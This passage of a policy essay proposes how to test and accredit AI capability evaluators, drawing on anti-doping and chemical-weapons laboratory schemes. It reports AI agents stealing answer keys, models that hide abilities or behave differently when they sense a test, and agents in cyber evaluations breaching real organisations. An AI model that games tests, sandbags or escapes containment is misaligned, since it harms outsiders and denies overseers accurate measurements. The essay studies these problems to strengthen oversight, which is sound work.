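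Each evaluator receives one of the copies, without being told which, and has to decide whether the model can solve problems of a stated difficulty in the language. An evaluator commits a miss if it reports that the trained copy can't, and a false alarm if it reports that the untrained copy can. The rules must specify what the evaluator may give the model, because if the prompt could include the whole manual, even the untrained copy might learn the language from it, and a positive report would be correct rather than a false alarm.

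The language has to be harmless because nobody should train a model to design pathogens just to check an evaluator. The test shows whether an evaluator can bring out an ability in general, but it is weaker evidence that the evaluator would recognise skill in biology. WADA has a similar problem with drugs too dangerous to give to volunteers.

The organiser could make the test harder by training a model to hold an ability back in ordinary use, so that an evaluator that asks only standard questions would miss it. This would test for the most worrying kind of miss. But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model came to hide through its own training, so a good result on the first kind might not carry over to the second.

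The organiser needs to measure any abilities that nobody added to the model. It could spend several months and a large budget testing one model and record every task the model completes. This record would show the minimum the model can do. If the organiser has a verified recording of the model breaking into a practice network, an evaluator that says the model cannot do so has missed that ability. But an evaluator that reports more abilities than the organiser found may simply have worked harder.

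False alarms are easier to check in AI evaluation than in anti-doping. An evaluator that says a model can do something should have a recording of the model doing it, which others can examine for cheating. Documenting that a model cannot do something is much harder. Summary figures such as a time horizon also require more caution, because they come from a curve fitted to results on many tasks and cannot be proved by any single recording.

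If the reference model is a well-known open model, an evaluator might recognise it by its style or ask it who made it, then look up its published scores. An invented language could also reveal the test, because it would look odd in a real commission. Neither matters much if the evaluator already knows it is being tested, as with WADA's blind samples, and still cannot work out the answer.

### Recordings with planted errors

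A recorded run contains everything a model wrote, every tool it used, what the tools returned and the score. Evaluators have to review such recordings anyway, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model solved the task or got the answer by cheating. An organiser could send out a batch of recorded runs, some with a known fault, and ask each evaluator which results are valid.

Real mistakes provide plenty of models for the faults:

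- The agent finds the answer key, and the run counts as a success.
- A file is missing, and the run counts as evidence that the model lacks the skill.
- The software cuts off a long answer before the model reaches its conclusion.
- The model answers correctly in an unusual format, and the software marks it wrong.
- An automatic grader records a refusal although the agent did half of the harmful task.

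An evaluator commits a miss when it accepts a faulty run and a false alarm when it rejects a sound one. Either error can bias a measurement upward or downward. For example, accepting a stolen answer makes the model look more capable than it is, while accepting a failure caused by a missing file makes it look less capable.

To create these faults, it is better to break the environment and then let a model run in it, so that the model's reaction is genuine. WADA prefers volunteers' urine to spiked urine for a similar reason. Editing the text of a recording would be easy, but a careful reader might notice. For example, if the organiser deletes a file from the recording, the model may still quote from it twenty steps later.

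The organiser can also be wrong about the runs it considers sound, as Houston's quality staff were about the drug sample they had contaminated. So several reviewers should check every recording before it is used in the test, and the organiser should reexamine any run that good evaluators mark differently from the answer key.

Some cases have no correct answer. In the third joint exercise, human graders disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The organiser should leave such cases out or specify in the instructions how to grade them. For example, if the instructions define cheating as failure, an evaluator that counts it as success has made an error. Without that instruction, evaluators that grade cheating differently are only following different conventions.

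Recordings are also safe. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A recording cannot act, so even a new evaluator could practise on dangerous material without running a dangerous model.

### One model, several evaluators

The joint exercises could become blind tests with a few changes. Each evaluator would receive the same model under a code name, work alone, and submit its result and recordings before seeing anyone else's. The organiser would then compare the submissions.

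Such a round could take two forms. In one, every evaluator follows the same detailed procedure, and the results should differ only by chance. A larger difference points to a fault like the one in Singapore's software. In the other, every evaluator tries to get the best performance it can from the model, and the organiser looks at which evaluator got the best. These two forms follow a distinction in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way but allows the prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

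In a round of the second kind, the highest verified result is a better standard than the average. In the 2024 reading test, the American result was well above the other two, so a scheme that rewards closeness to the average would have marked down the team that got the most out of the model. To rule out luck, the organiser would repeat the winning method on its own copy of the model. An evaluator's result would then count as a miss if it fell far short of the repeated result, and as a false alarm if the evaluator's recordings did not support its claim.

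In the third joint exercise, each model's results varied between attempts on about half of the puzzles in the easier set (49 per cent for one model and 57 per cent for the other), with the model solving the puzzle on some attempts and failing on others. With only one attempt per puzzle, two equally good evaluators would look different by chance. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be a reasonable minimum for similar puzzles.

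Institutes already evaluate new models together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint work by the British institute and its American counterpart on a Chinese model released that July. For little extra money, two institutes in this position could each deposit a separate result with a third party before they discuss the model. Timing is the most obvious thing that could reveal a blind test, because evaluators that all receive an unnamed model in the same week will guess that they are in a test round.

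### Concealed tests in ordinary work

A double-blind test of an AI evaluator would look like an ordinary commission. A developer or government would ask for an evaluation of a new model but supply a reference model instead, or include one among several versions. Developers often supply more than one version anyway. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model and another with its safeguards removed. A correct answer, a miss and a false alarm would be defined as they are in an open test with a reference model.

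A false commission would be much harder to disguise than a false doping control form. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's private reasoning, a guide to its harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk, all under a confidentiality agreement. A false commission would need convincing versions of all these. The model's speed, price, writing style and knowledge of recent events would also have to fit the cover story. An evaluator that talks to the developer's engineers every week would probably notice the deception.

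The developer would also have to know about the test. If it learned that one evaluator regularly misses hidden abilities, it could choose that evaluator for its next risky model. The organiser could reduce this danger by hosting the reference model and telling the developer only that one of several versions is a test. But the developer would still recognise its own models, so a government customer would be a safer partner.

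Evaluators also take on too few commissions for blind tests to produce results quickly. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity delays some measurements and that METR may skip some releases. A fake commission would take staff away from evaluating a real model. If one of an evaluator's 20 commissions a year were a blind test, collecting 59 results would take 59 years.

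Hiding small test items in ordinary work is more practical. A customer that supplies its own set of tasks could include one with a missing file and see whether the evaluator reports it. An evaluator's quality manager could add old recordings with known faults to the reviewers' daily work, much as Houston's quality division gave its analysts fake cases. Reviewers would have no obvious way to tell these recordings from the hundreds of others they check. These items can show whether staff check recordings as carefully in routine work as in an announced test.

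### What 59 correct results would show

An evaluator that misses 5 per cent of faults has a 0.95 chance of finding any one of them, so its chance of finding 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent. For 58 in a row, the chance is 5.1 per cent. So 59 is the smallest number of faults found in a row that shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that an evaluator misses fewer than 5 per cent.

A perfect record is a harsh requirement, though. An evaluator that misses only 1 per cent would fail it almost half the time. The organiser can allow a miss or two if it uses more items:

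| Misses allowed | Items needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance of passing for an evaluator that misses 1% | Chance of passing for one that misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |

These figures cover only misses. To show that false alarms are also below 5 per cent, the evaluator needs at least another 59 sound runs. The items must also differ from each other, because an evaluator could catch 59 missing files and still miss a stolen answer.

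Running this many full evaluations would be too expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost $17,332 to $49,791 each, so 59 would cost $1.0 million to $2.9 million per evaluator. That covers only one benchmark and excludes staff time, and a decision about a capability threshold normally needs several kinds of test.

The cost of using recordings is less certain, but a rough estimate is possible. If a reviewer spends half a day on each run at 150 dollars an hour, reviewing 59 runs costs about 35,000 dollars. If an expert takes two days to prepare each recording at the same rate, the set costs about 142,000 dollars, or about 14,000 per evaluator if ten evaluators share it. The total is around 50,000 dollars per evaluator, between a sixtieth and a twentieth of the cost of the full evaluations. Even if every review took two full days, the total would be less than a sixth of the cost of the cheapest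 full evaluations.

Full evaluations could become cheaper. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and uses the saved computing where uncertainty is still high. But NAAIMES considers it an open question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations are good practice. An evaluator that saves money by giving the model less time to work may cause the misses that the organiser is trying to detect.

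A sensible programme would combine the two. Each evaluator might review 120 recordings a year, half of them faulty, and carry out three full evaluations of reference models. Three correct results would show only that an evaluator's miss rate is below 63 per cent, but three tests are better at exposing bad evaluators. An evaluator that fails to bring out a model's abilities half the time would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one miss, and the organiser could then find out why.

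### No known maximum

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows the best a model can do. A urine sample contains a fixed amount of a drug however well a laboratory measures it, but a model's best performance depends on prompts, tools and computing budget, and someone may always find a better combination. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a puzzle game on which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI changed only two settings, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

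An organiser that had set its reference value with the official harness would have been badly wrong, and could have accused an accurate evaluator of a false alarm. A measured reference value should therefore count only as a minimum, and the organiser should raise it whenever someone submits a better result that passes checks.

Even then, if a model has an ability that neither the organiser nor any evaluator brings out, the scheme can't detect the mistake, because they will all wrongly agree that the model lacks it. Added abilities help because the organiser knows they are there, but they can only measure how well evaluators find the kinds of ability that organisers think of adding.

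### Ageing and recognition

Reference models also become outdated quickly. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, even though METR's evaluation of Sol and ARC Prize's results for Astra came out only about three months apart, in June and September. Evaluators that can get last year's model to perform at its best may not know how to do the same with this year's.

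The task suites that evaluators use also change. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Because two in five of the old tasks were gone or altered, a reference value from the old suite could not simply carry over to the new one.

The organiser would have to replace its reference models perhaps twice a year, which seems feasible. It could repeat the same additional training on each new strong open model. Moonshot AI, for instance, planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 11 days after its launch. The organiser could not use the most advanced closed models unless their developers cooperated. Recordings should stay useful for longer, because faults such as a missing file don't change from year to year. But new models will find new ways of cheating, so the organiser would need to add recordings of those.

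A model may realise that it is being tested, a problem with no counterpart in anti-doping. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. In the third joint exercise, graders working in English found at least seven cases in which agents seemed to know that they were in a simulation. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test might do one thing for the organiser and another for the evaluator, so the reference value would no longer be fixed.

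Recordings avoid the problem of a model changing its behaviour when it detects signs of a test, because the behaviour is already complete. Some recordings could include a remark by the model that the task looks artificial, to check whether the evaluator reports the remark and treats the result with caution. For live reference models, the organiser can choose ones that have shown little sign of such awareness, or give the evaluator the same tasks and software that the organiser used. The second option makes the comparison fairer but tests less of the evaluator's skill, because it leaves the evaluator less to do. The model may also still behave differently from one run to the next.

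### Few evaluators, exact copies

WADA can calculate a consensus value from about 30 laboratories. The AI network has ten members, and only three of them ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise. If evaluators' errors are independent, an average of 30 results is about three times as precise as an average of three. But the errors may not be independent, since evaluators share software and public question sets. A bug in a widely used program would shift many results in the same direction.

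A scheme for AI evaluators would therefore have to rely much less on consensus than WADA does. It could instead use added abilities, planted errors and verified recordings, which do not need many participants. Some of the infrastructure may come from programmes with a different purpose. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, has begun offering to test volunteers' AI models on data that the developers have not seen. An organiser of blind tests would test the evaluators instead, by giving them a model whose answers the organiser already knows, but would also need sealed data and common scoring rules.

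The organiser of AI tests can also copy a model exactly, which is a large advantage over WADA. Every evaluator can receive the same file, so the organiser never runs out of samples and can skip WADA's checks for homogeneity and stability. If an evaluator disputes its mark, a third party can repeat the work on an identical copy years later, whereas an athlete has one B bottle. The organiser could also send the same model to the same evaluator twice, once openly and once under another name, and compare the results, as Davis and colleagues did with drug-testing laboratories.

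Identical copies of a model can produce different scores. The 2024 pilot exercise lists hardware, hosting and numerical compression of the model among the small differences that can change a score, and most models also generate text partly at random. The organiser should standardise these conditions or host the model itself. Hosting also protects the test, because an evaluator with a leaked copy of the full reference model could study it for months before the next round, and the organiser would have to train a new one.

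## What accreditation and suspension rules would AI evaluators need?

As of October 2026, no government or company appears to have required AI evaluators to prove their skill on models or recordings with known answers. Existing rules mostly require evaluators to register, apply or show qualifications.

| Arrangement | Timing | Does it test the evaluator's competence? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No, but a state agency reviews applications and could add a test |
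| California, AB 1405 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | No, it only registers auditors |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | No, it requires competence but gives nobody the job of checking it |
| EU, evaluations by the Commission | Detailed rules in force since 10 August 2026 | No, the Commission selects experts on their qualifications |
| EU, Code of Practice | Published in July 2025 | No, developers appoint evaluators they consider qualified |
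| Companies' pledges on embedded evaluators | September 2026 | No |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | In use for laboratories of all kinds | Partly, through inspections and comparisons between laboratories |

California has gone furthest in regulating the evaluators themselves. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence. Repeated wrong results would presumably be grounds too, but someone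 would first have to discover the errors.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. The law does not require developers to hire a designated organisation, and the main legal benefit of doing so is modest. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

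AB 1405, signed the same day, will bar unregistered auditors from selling certain AI audits in California starting in 2029. An auditor must file its certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Only auditors that make claims about the accuracy of their methods have to explain the basis for those claims. The law covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a body that only measures what models can do may not have to register.

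Lawmakers also weakened the bill's rule on changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that the bill to register AI auditors was "premature" because no objective standards exist for judging them, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. She was right that a register cannot separate good auditors from bad ones, but that is a stronger reason to test auditors than to leave them unregistered.

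Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", but the developer chooses the auditor and the law names no body to accredit auditors. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, so Illinois developers may have to choose their first auditors before any state has designated one.

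The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, but does not have to measure the model's abilities again. The auditor could therefore find full compliance even if the evaluator the developer relied on had missed a dangerous ability.

### What the European Union requires

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

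The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is strong on access. It lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps the test questions secret so that the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.

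The same rules are weaker on poor work. The Commission can dismiss an expert who is no longer independent or who fails to protect confidential information. It can also dismiss one if a developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert lacks the qualities the AI Act requires, which include competence. But a developer has reason to complain about an expert who exaggerates its model's abilities, not about one who misses them. The regulation lists no other ground for dismissing an expert who misses them.

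Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) promise to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can claim an exemption if they cannot find a qualified evaluator or if the model is about as safe as one already shown to comply, according to a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The criteria for a qualified evaluator are still undecided. The EU's AI Office was seeking experts for a workshop on the question in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

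### Pledges and general standards

The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. These embedded evaluators could see much more than visitors do. However, the pledges do not show whether the evaluators each company admits are competent, and evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may find it harder to criticise them.

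Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable, and a company can comply by hiring an auditor whose work nobody checks.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the most useful of the international standards because it concerns the quality of test results. Assessors watch a laboratory work and check its methods, and under the standard laboratories are expected to compare results with each other where suitable schemes exist. Hardly any such schemes exist for AI capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify such management. An auditor could meet both and still be unable to get a model to perform at its best.

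### Keeping the model inside the test

In 2026, AI models that were supposed to attack only practice targets reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company later halted external cyber evaluations. Agents in a routine UK AISI test also acted against real people and organisations.

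An anti-doping laboratory's mistakes mostly harm athletes and its own customers, whereas an AI evaluator's can harm a company that doesn't know about the test. The better a team is at bringing out a model's hacking ability, the more damage it will do if it leaves an internet connection open. Measuring a model's abilities well is not evidence that a team can contain it safely, so accreditation has to test the two separately.

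Current rules barely cover a model that breaks into a company during a test. California's SB 813 includes "lapses in cybersecurity" among the grounds for suspension, but that may only be about stopping secrets from leaking out. The EU regulation requires experts to keep up security protocols, which are also meant to prevent leaks. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or damage on a very large scale, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count.

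An accreditor could test containment cheaply and without a dangerous model. It would give the evaluator a harmless program to run in place of the model, and the program would try to contact a server that the accreditor owns. If the server receives a message, the test environment has a leak. The accreditor should repeat the test without warning, because evaluators change their settings from one job to the next. If one setup in 100 has a leak, an evaluator that prepares 200 setups a year has an 87 per cent chance of at least one leak that year.

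Someone who did not build the environment should also check it before each cyber test. An evaluator should have to stop the test at the first sign of escape, and tell the accreditor, the developer and the affected organisation within 24 hours. The evaluator's insurance should cover damage to outsiders.

### How the chemical-weapons laboratories do it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Its inspectors send samples that need off-site analysis to laboratories the OPCW has designated.

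To gain OPCW designation, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and good marks in the OPCW's own proficiency tests. It must then take part in a test at least once a year, and its last three results must include at least two As and a B. A laboratory that reports a false positive fails the test. If a laboratory's marks fall below the minimum, the OPCW suspends its designation and sends it no samples until its results are good enough again.

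This rule is much simpler than WADA's points system. Nobody has to decide whether two errors had the same cause, and a host country cannot easily use an important upcoming event to argue for a delay. But the rule can be harsh on good laboratories. A laboratory that gets an A 90 per cent of the time, a B 5 per cent of the time and a worse mark the other 5 per cent would be below the minimum about 15 per cent of the time.

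Laboratories know when the OPCW is testing them, so its tests would miss fraud like Moscow's. The treaty partly addresses this by requiring at least two designated laboratories to analyse samples sent off site. Many of these laboratories belong to governments, so the protection comes more from comparing results between countries than from excluding governments. AI evaluation needs similar comparisons between countries, because government institutes do some of the best work in the field.

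A treaty also obliges states to admit inspectors, which no private accreditor can do. But treaties are very slow compared with AI development. After many years of negotiation, the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force four years later, in 1997.

Accreditation could start sooner by using existing laws. Illinois could accept it as proof of an auditor's competence, and the AI Office could refer to it when defining a qualified evaluator. SB 813 already directs California's agency to consider standards from international organisations. A treaty could later add compulsory access without changing how the accreditor tests evaluators.

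### A possible set of rules

| Subject | Rule | Compared with anti-doping |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | An international body with no evaluators or developers on its board | Altered |
| Independence | No developer runs an evaluator or supplies more than a quarter of its income; no government institute alone clears a model from its own country | Altered |
| Funding | Developers pay a levy, and the accreditor assigns the evaluator | New |
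| Access | Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own testers and report any refusal | New |
| Scope | Separate accreditation for each type of capability | Borrowed |
| Workload | A yearly minimum that includes test material | Altered |
| Second opinion | A second evaluator checks findings that a model is below a capability threshold | Altered |
| Raw logs | Automatic deposit during the test, with a fixed quota of random checks | Altered |
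| Containment | Separate test, repeated without warning | New |
| Partial restriction | A fault in one type of work stops only that work | Borrowed |
| Suspension | At once for dishonesty or a serious escape; otherwise for faults that persist or affect all work | Altered |
| Appeal | An outside panel reviews an urgent suspension within 14 days | Altered |
| Past findings | Another evaluator rechecks those the same fault may have affected | Altered |
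| Reserve capacity | At least three evaluators for each capability, with paid spare time | New |

Evaluators would first get ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from a national body, as anti-doping laboratories do. The international accreditor would then test how well they evaluate AI. The existing network of government institutes can't simply take on this role, because its members are evaluators and would be assessing themselves. The accreditor should also have its own work checked under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisers of proficiency tests.

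AI evaluators would need a different independence rule from WADA's, because barring governments would exclude some of the strongest evaluators. The limit on income from one developer has no equivalent in anti-doping, where a laboratory can depend on one large customer for most of its samples.

Payment creates a bigger conflict of interest in AI than in sport, because athletes do not choose the laboratory or pay for the test, while AI developers often choose and pay their evaluators. SB 813, AB 1405 and the Illinois law all let the company under assessment pay the evaluator. SB 813 and the Illinois law forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The EU avoids this problem for the members of its scientific panel, who are paid under the Commission's rules, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex.

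A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise at least 500,000 dollars a year from each developer that the Illinois audits cover. That would pay for about ten benchmark runs at the highest price ARC Prize paid to test GPT-6 Astra, or fewer after staff costs. The accreditor would choose evaluators at random from those accredited for the relevant tests and with enough time to run them, so that it could not reward its favourites. Developers could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or poor security, but not over its methods.

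### What evaluators see and how much they do

A laboratory receives the urine it has to analyse, whereas an AI evaluator can examine only what the developer allows. Evaluators should therefore get access like that in the EU regulation, including a version of the model without safeguards. If a developer refuses any access, the evaluator should state this in its report. AB 1405 has a useful rule requiring auditors to describe material gaps in their evidence and access.

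Accreditation for AI evaluators can be limited to particular kinds of tests, almost exactly as it is for anti-doping laboratories. Skill at cyber tests is little evidence that an evaluator can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The OPCW likewise designates laboratories separately for environmental and biomedical samples.

WADA's minimum of 3,000 samples has no direct equivalent for AI evaluators, because one might complete only 20 commissions a year. A sensible minimum might be two real evaluations in each area of accreditation, plus the yearly set of three reference models and 120 recordings. Most of this is test material, so a new evaluator could stay in practice without having to please a large developer.

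### Checking a finding before and after it counts

WADA requires new laboratories to get a second opinion on positive results. In AI evaluation, missing an ability is usually more dangerous than a false alarm, because it can let a developer release a model without the safeguards it needs. New AI evaluators should therefore get a second opinion on findings that a model is below a threshold. False alarms can also do harm, but recordings make them easier to check.

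If two evaluators each miss one dangerous ability in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss a given ability only 4 per cent of the time. But evaluators share software and methods. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared flaw, the figure rises to about 11 per cent. The second evaluator should therefore use different software where it can, and should not see the first result until it has submitted its own.

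Inspectors can compare raw data with reports more easily in AI evaluation than in anti-doping, because the evaluator's software can send a complete log to secure storage while the test is running. If a developer does not want its secrets stored elsewhere, the software can instead send a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the log that no longer matches if anyone changes the log later. The full log would stay with the developer for inspectors to read.

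An evaluator that wanted to change its conclusion would usually have to alter the results of many runs. If it altered 2 per cent of them, inspectors who compared 100 randomly chosen logs with the reported results would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one altered result. An evaluator could also cheat by using weak prompts on purpose. Its logs would then be genuine, so the second evaluator would be more likely than the inspectors to notice.

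The Illinois law could interfere with these rules because it lets developers ban auditors from copying material or taking notes, and the state receives only a redacted report. Some of these limits keep dangerous information from leaking, but together they could make it impossible to find out later why an auditor reached the wrong conclusion.

### From restriction to appeal

Partial restriction suits AI evaluators even better than laboratories, because laboratories have to run their standard tests together. An AI evaluator with a fault in its biology tests can keep testing cyber abilities with little trouble.

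The recordings allow a fairly reliable trigger. Suppose an evaluator faces a restriction if it misses seven or more of the 60 faulty recordings in a year. If its misses are independent, the chances are:

| Share of faults the evaluator misses | Chance of a restriction in a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 97% |

This trigger is less likely to suspend good evaluators and more likely to suspend bad ones than WADA's limit of three misses in 20 positives, because it uses more test items. An evaluator that finds and corrects the fault could return as soon as it passes a new set of recordings.

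An evaluator would be suspended for problems that affect all its work, such as dishonesty, loss of independence or poor containment. It would also be suspended if it had been restricted and did not correct the fault. WADA's usual maximum suspension of six months is a long time in AI, and an evaluator returning after that long might never have tested the latest models. Before returning, it should have to pass tests on current reference models rather than the ones it failed with.

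AB 1405 requires written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem before the agency removes an auditor. This is fair for technical faults, but when the accreditor suspects fraud, it should secure the evaluator's logs before giving notice, because the Moscow laboratory used advance notice to destroy and swap samples.

Under WADA's rules, a provisional suspension can last for weeks before anyone outside WADA reviews it. A faster appeal matters in AI because a developer could use a complaint to get an evaluator suspended just before an unfavorable result. The suspension would stay in force during the 14 days, but the accreditor would have to show the panel evidence other than the developer's complaint.

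### Old findings and spare capacity

After a suspension, another evaluator should recheck earlier findings that the same fault may have affected, starting with models that people still use and that the first evaluator had placed just below a threshold. Those findings would count as unconfirmed until they are rechecked. If a recheck finds an ability that the first evaluator missed, the developer would have to add the safeguards that the threshold requires.

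A recheck works only if someone has kept the exact model and the software around it. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, and Illinois requires developers to keep audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but neither law requires anyone to keep the model. Developers should have to keep it for as long as they keep the report. If anyone can download the model, a recheck after release may come too late because the developer cannot recall the copies, so these models need the second opinion before release.

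Covering for a suspended evaluator is expensive when there are few evaluators, because each needs more spare capacity. If three evaluators of equal size share the work, two can take over the third's share only if all three normally use no more than two-thirds of their capacity. With 30 evaluators, as in anti-doping, each could use almost 97 per cent. The levy would have to pay evaluators partly for being available, and developers would probably complain about paying for idle staff.

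### Objections

Standards could keep an immature science from improving. Evaluators might keep using an approved method after better ones appear, or spend their time learning to spot the kinds of error in the test recordings. The accreditor can avoid some of this by judging results and letting evaluators choose their methods. It could also replace a third of the recordings each year and issue quick updates like WADA's technical letters. The test items would still influence what evaluators practise, but that seems acceptable because the alternative is to trust methods with unknown error rates.

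Regulators may also be unable to suspend an evaluator without halting oversight. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the AI safety community has about a year and a half to build the expertise that the Illinois audits need. If only one evaluator has the staff and security clearance for some biological tests, regulators will be very reluctant to suspend it, even if the rules require it. In that case, outside experts could supervise its work and confirm its findings, as they did for the Rio laboratory's positives during the Olympics. This would not be enough if the evaluator had been dishonest.

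The EU's Code of Practice makes the shortage worse by excusing developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. A suspension could therefore lead to less testing. It would be better to treat a model's abilities as unknown and require the stricter safeguards until someone tests it. Developers would then have a reason to help pay for reserve evaluators.

The levy addresses much of the concern that developers will choose lenient evaluators, but a developer can still offer an evaluator's staff better-paid jobs, or make access slow and unpleasant for evaluators it dislikes. Restoring the 12-month job ban that California dropped would help with the job offers, but it would also make it harder to recruit evaluators from a small group of specialists. The accreditor could reduce the access problems by publishing how long each developer takes to provide access.

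States may also shield their own evaluators and companies. Russia's sports ministry shielded its laboratory, and AI matters far more to governments than Olympic medals do. Requiring a second evaluator from another country would make a false result harder to sustain, and an automatic suspension rule like the OPCW's would leave less room for political pressure. But a government could refuse foreign evaluators on national security grounds, and some refusals would be reasonable. Other countries could then treat the model as untested and restrict its sale. Sale restrictions would give them no leverage over a model that a government or company used only internally, and they probably could not get such a model tested without a treaty.
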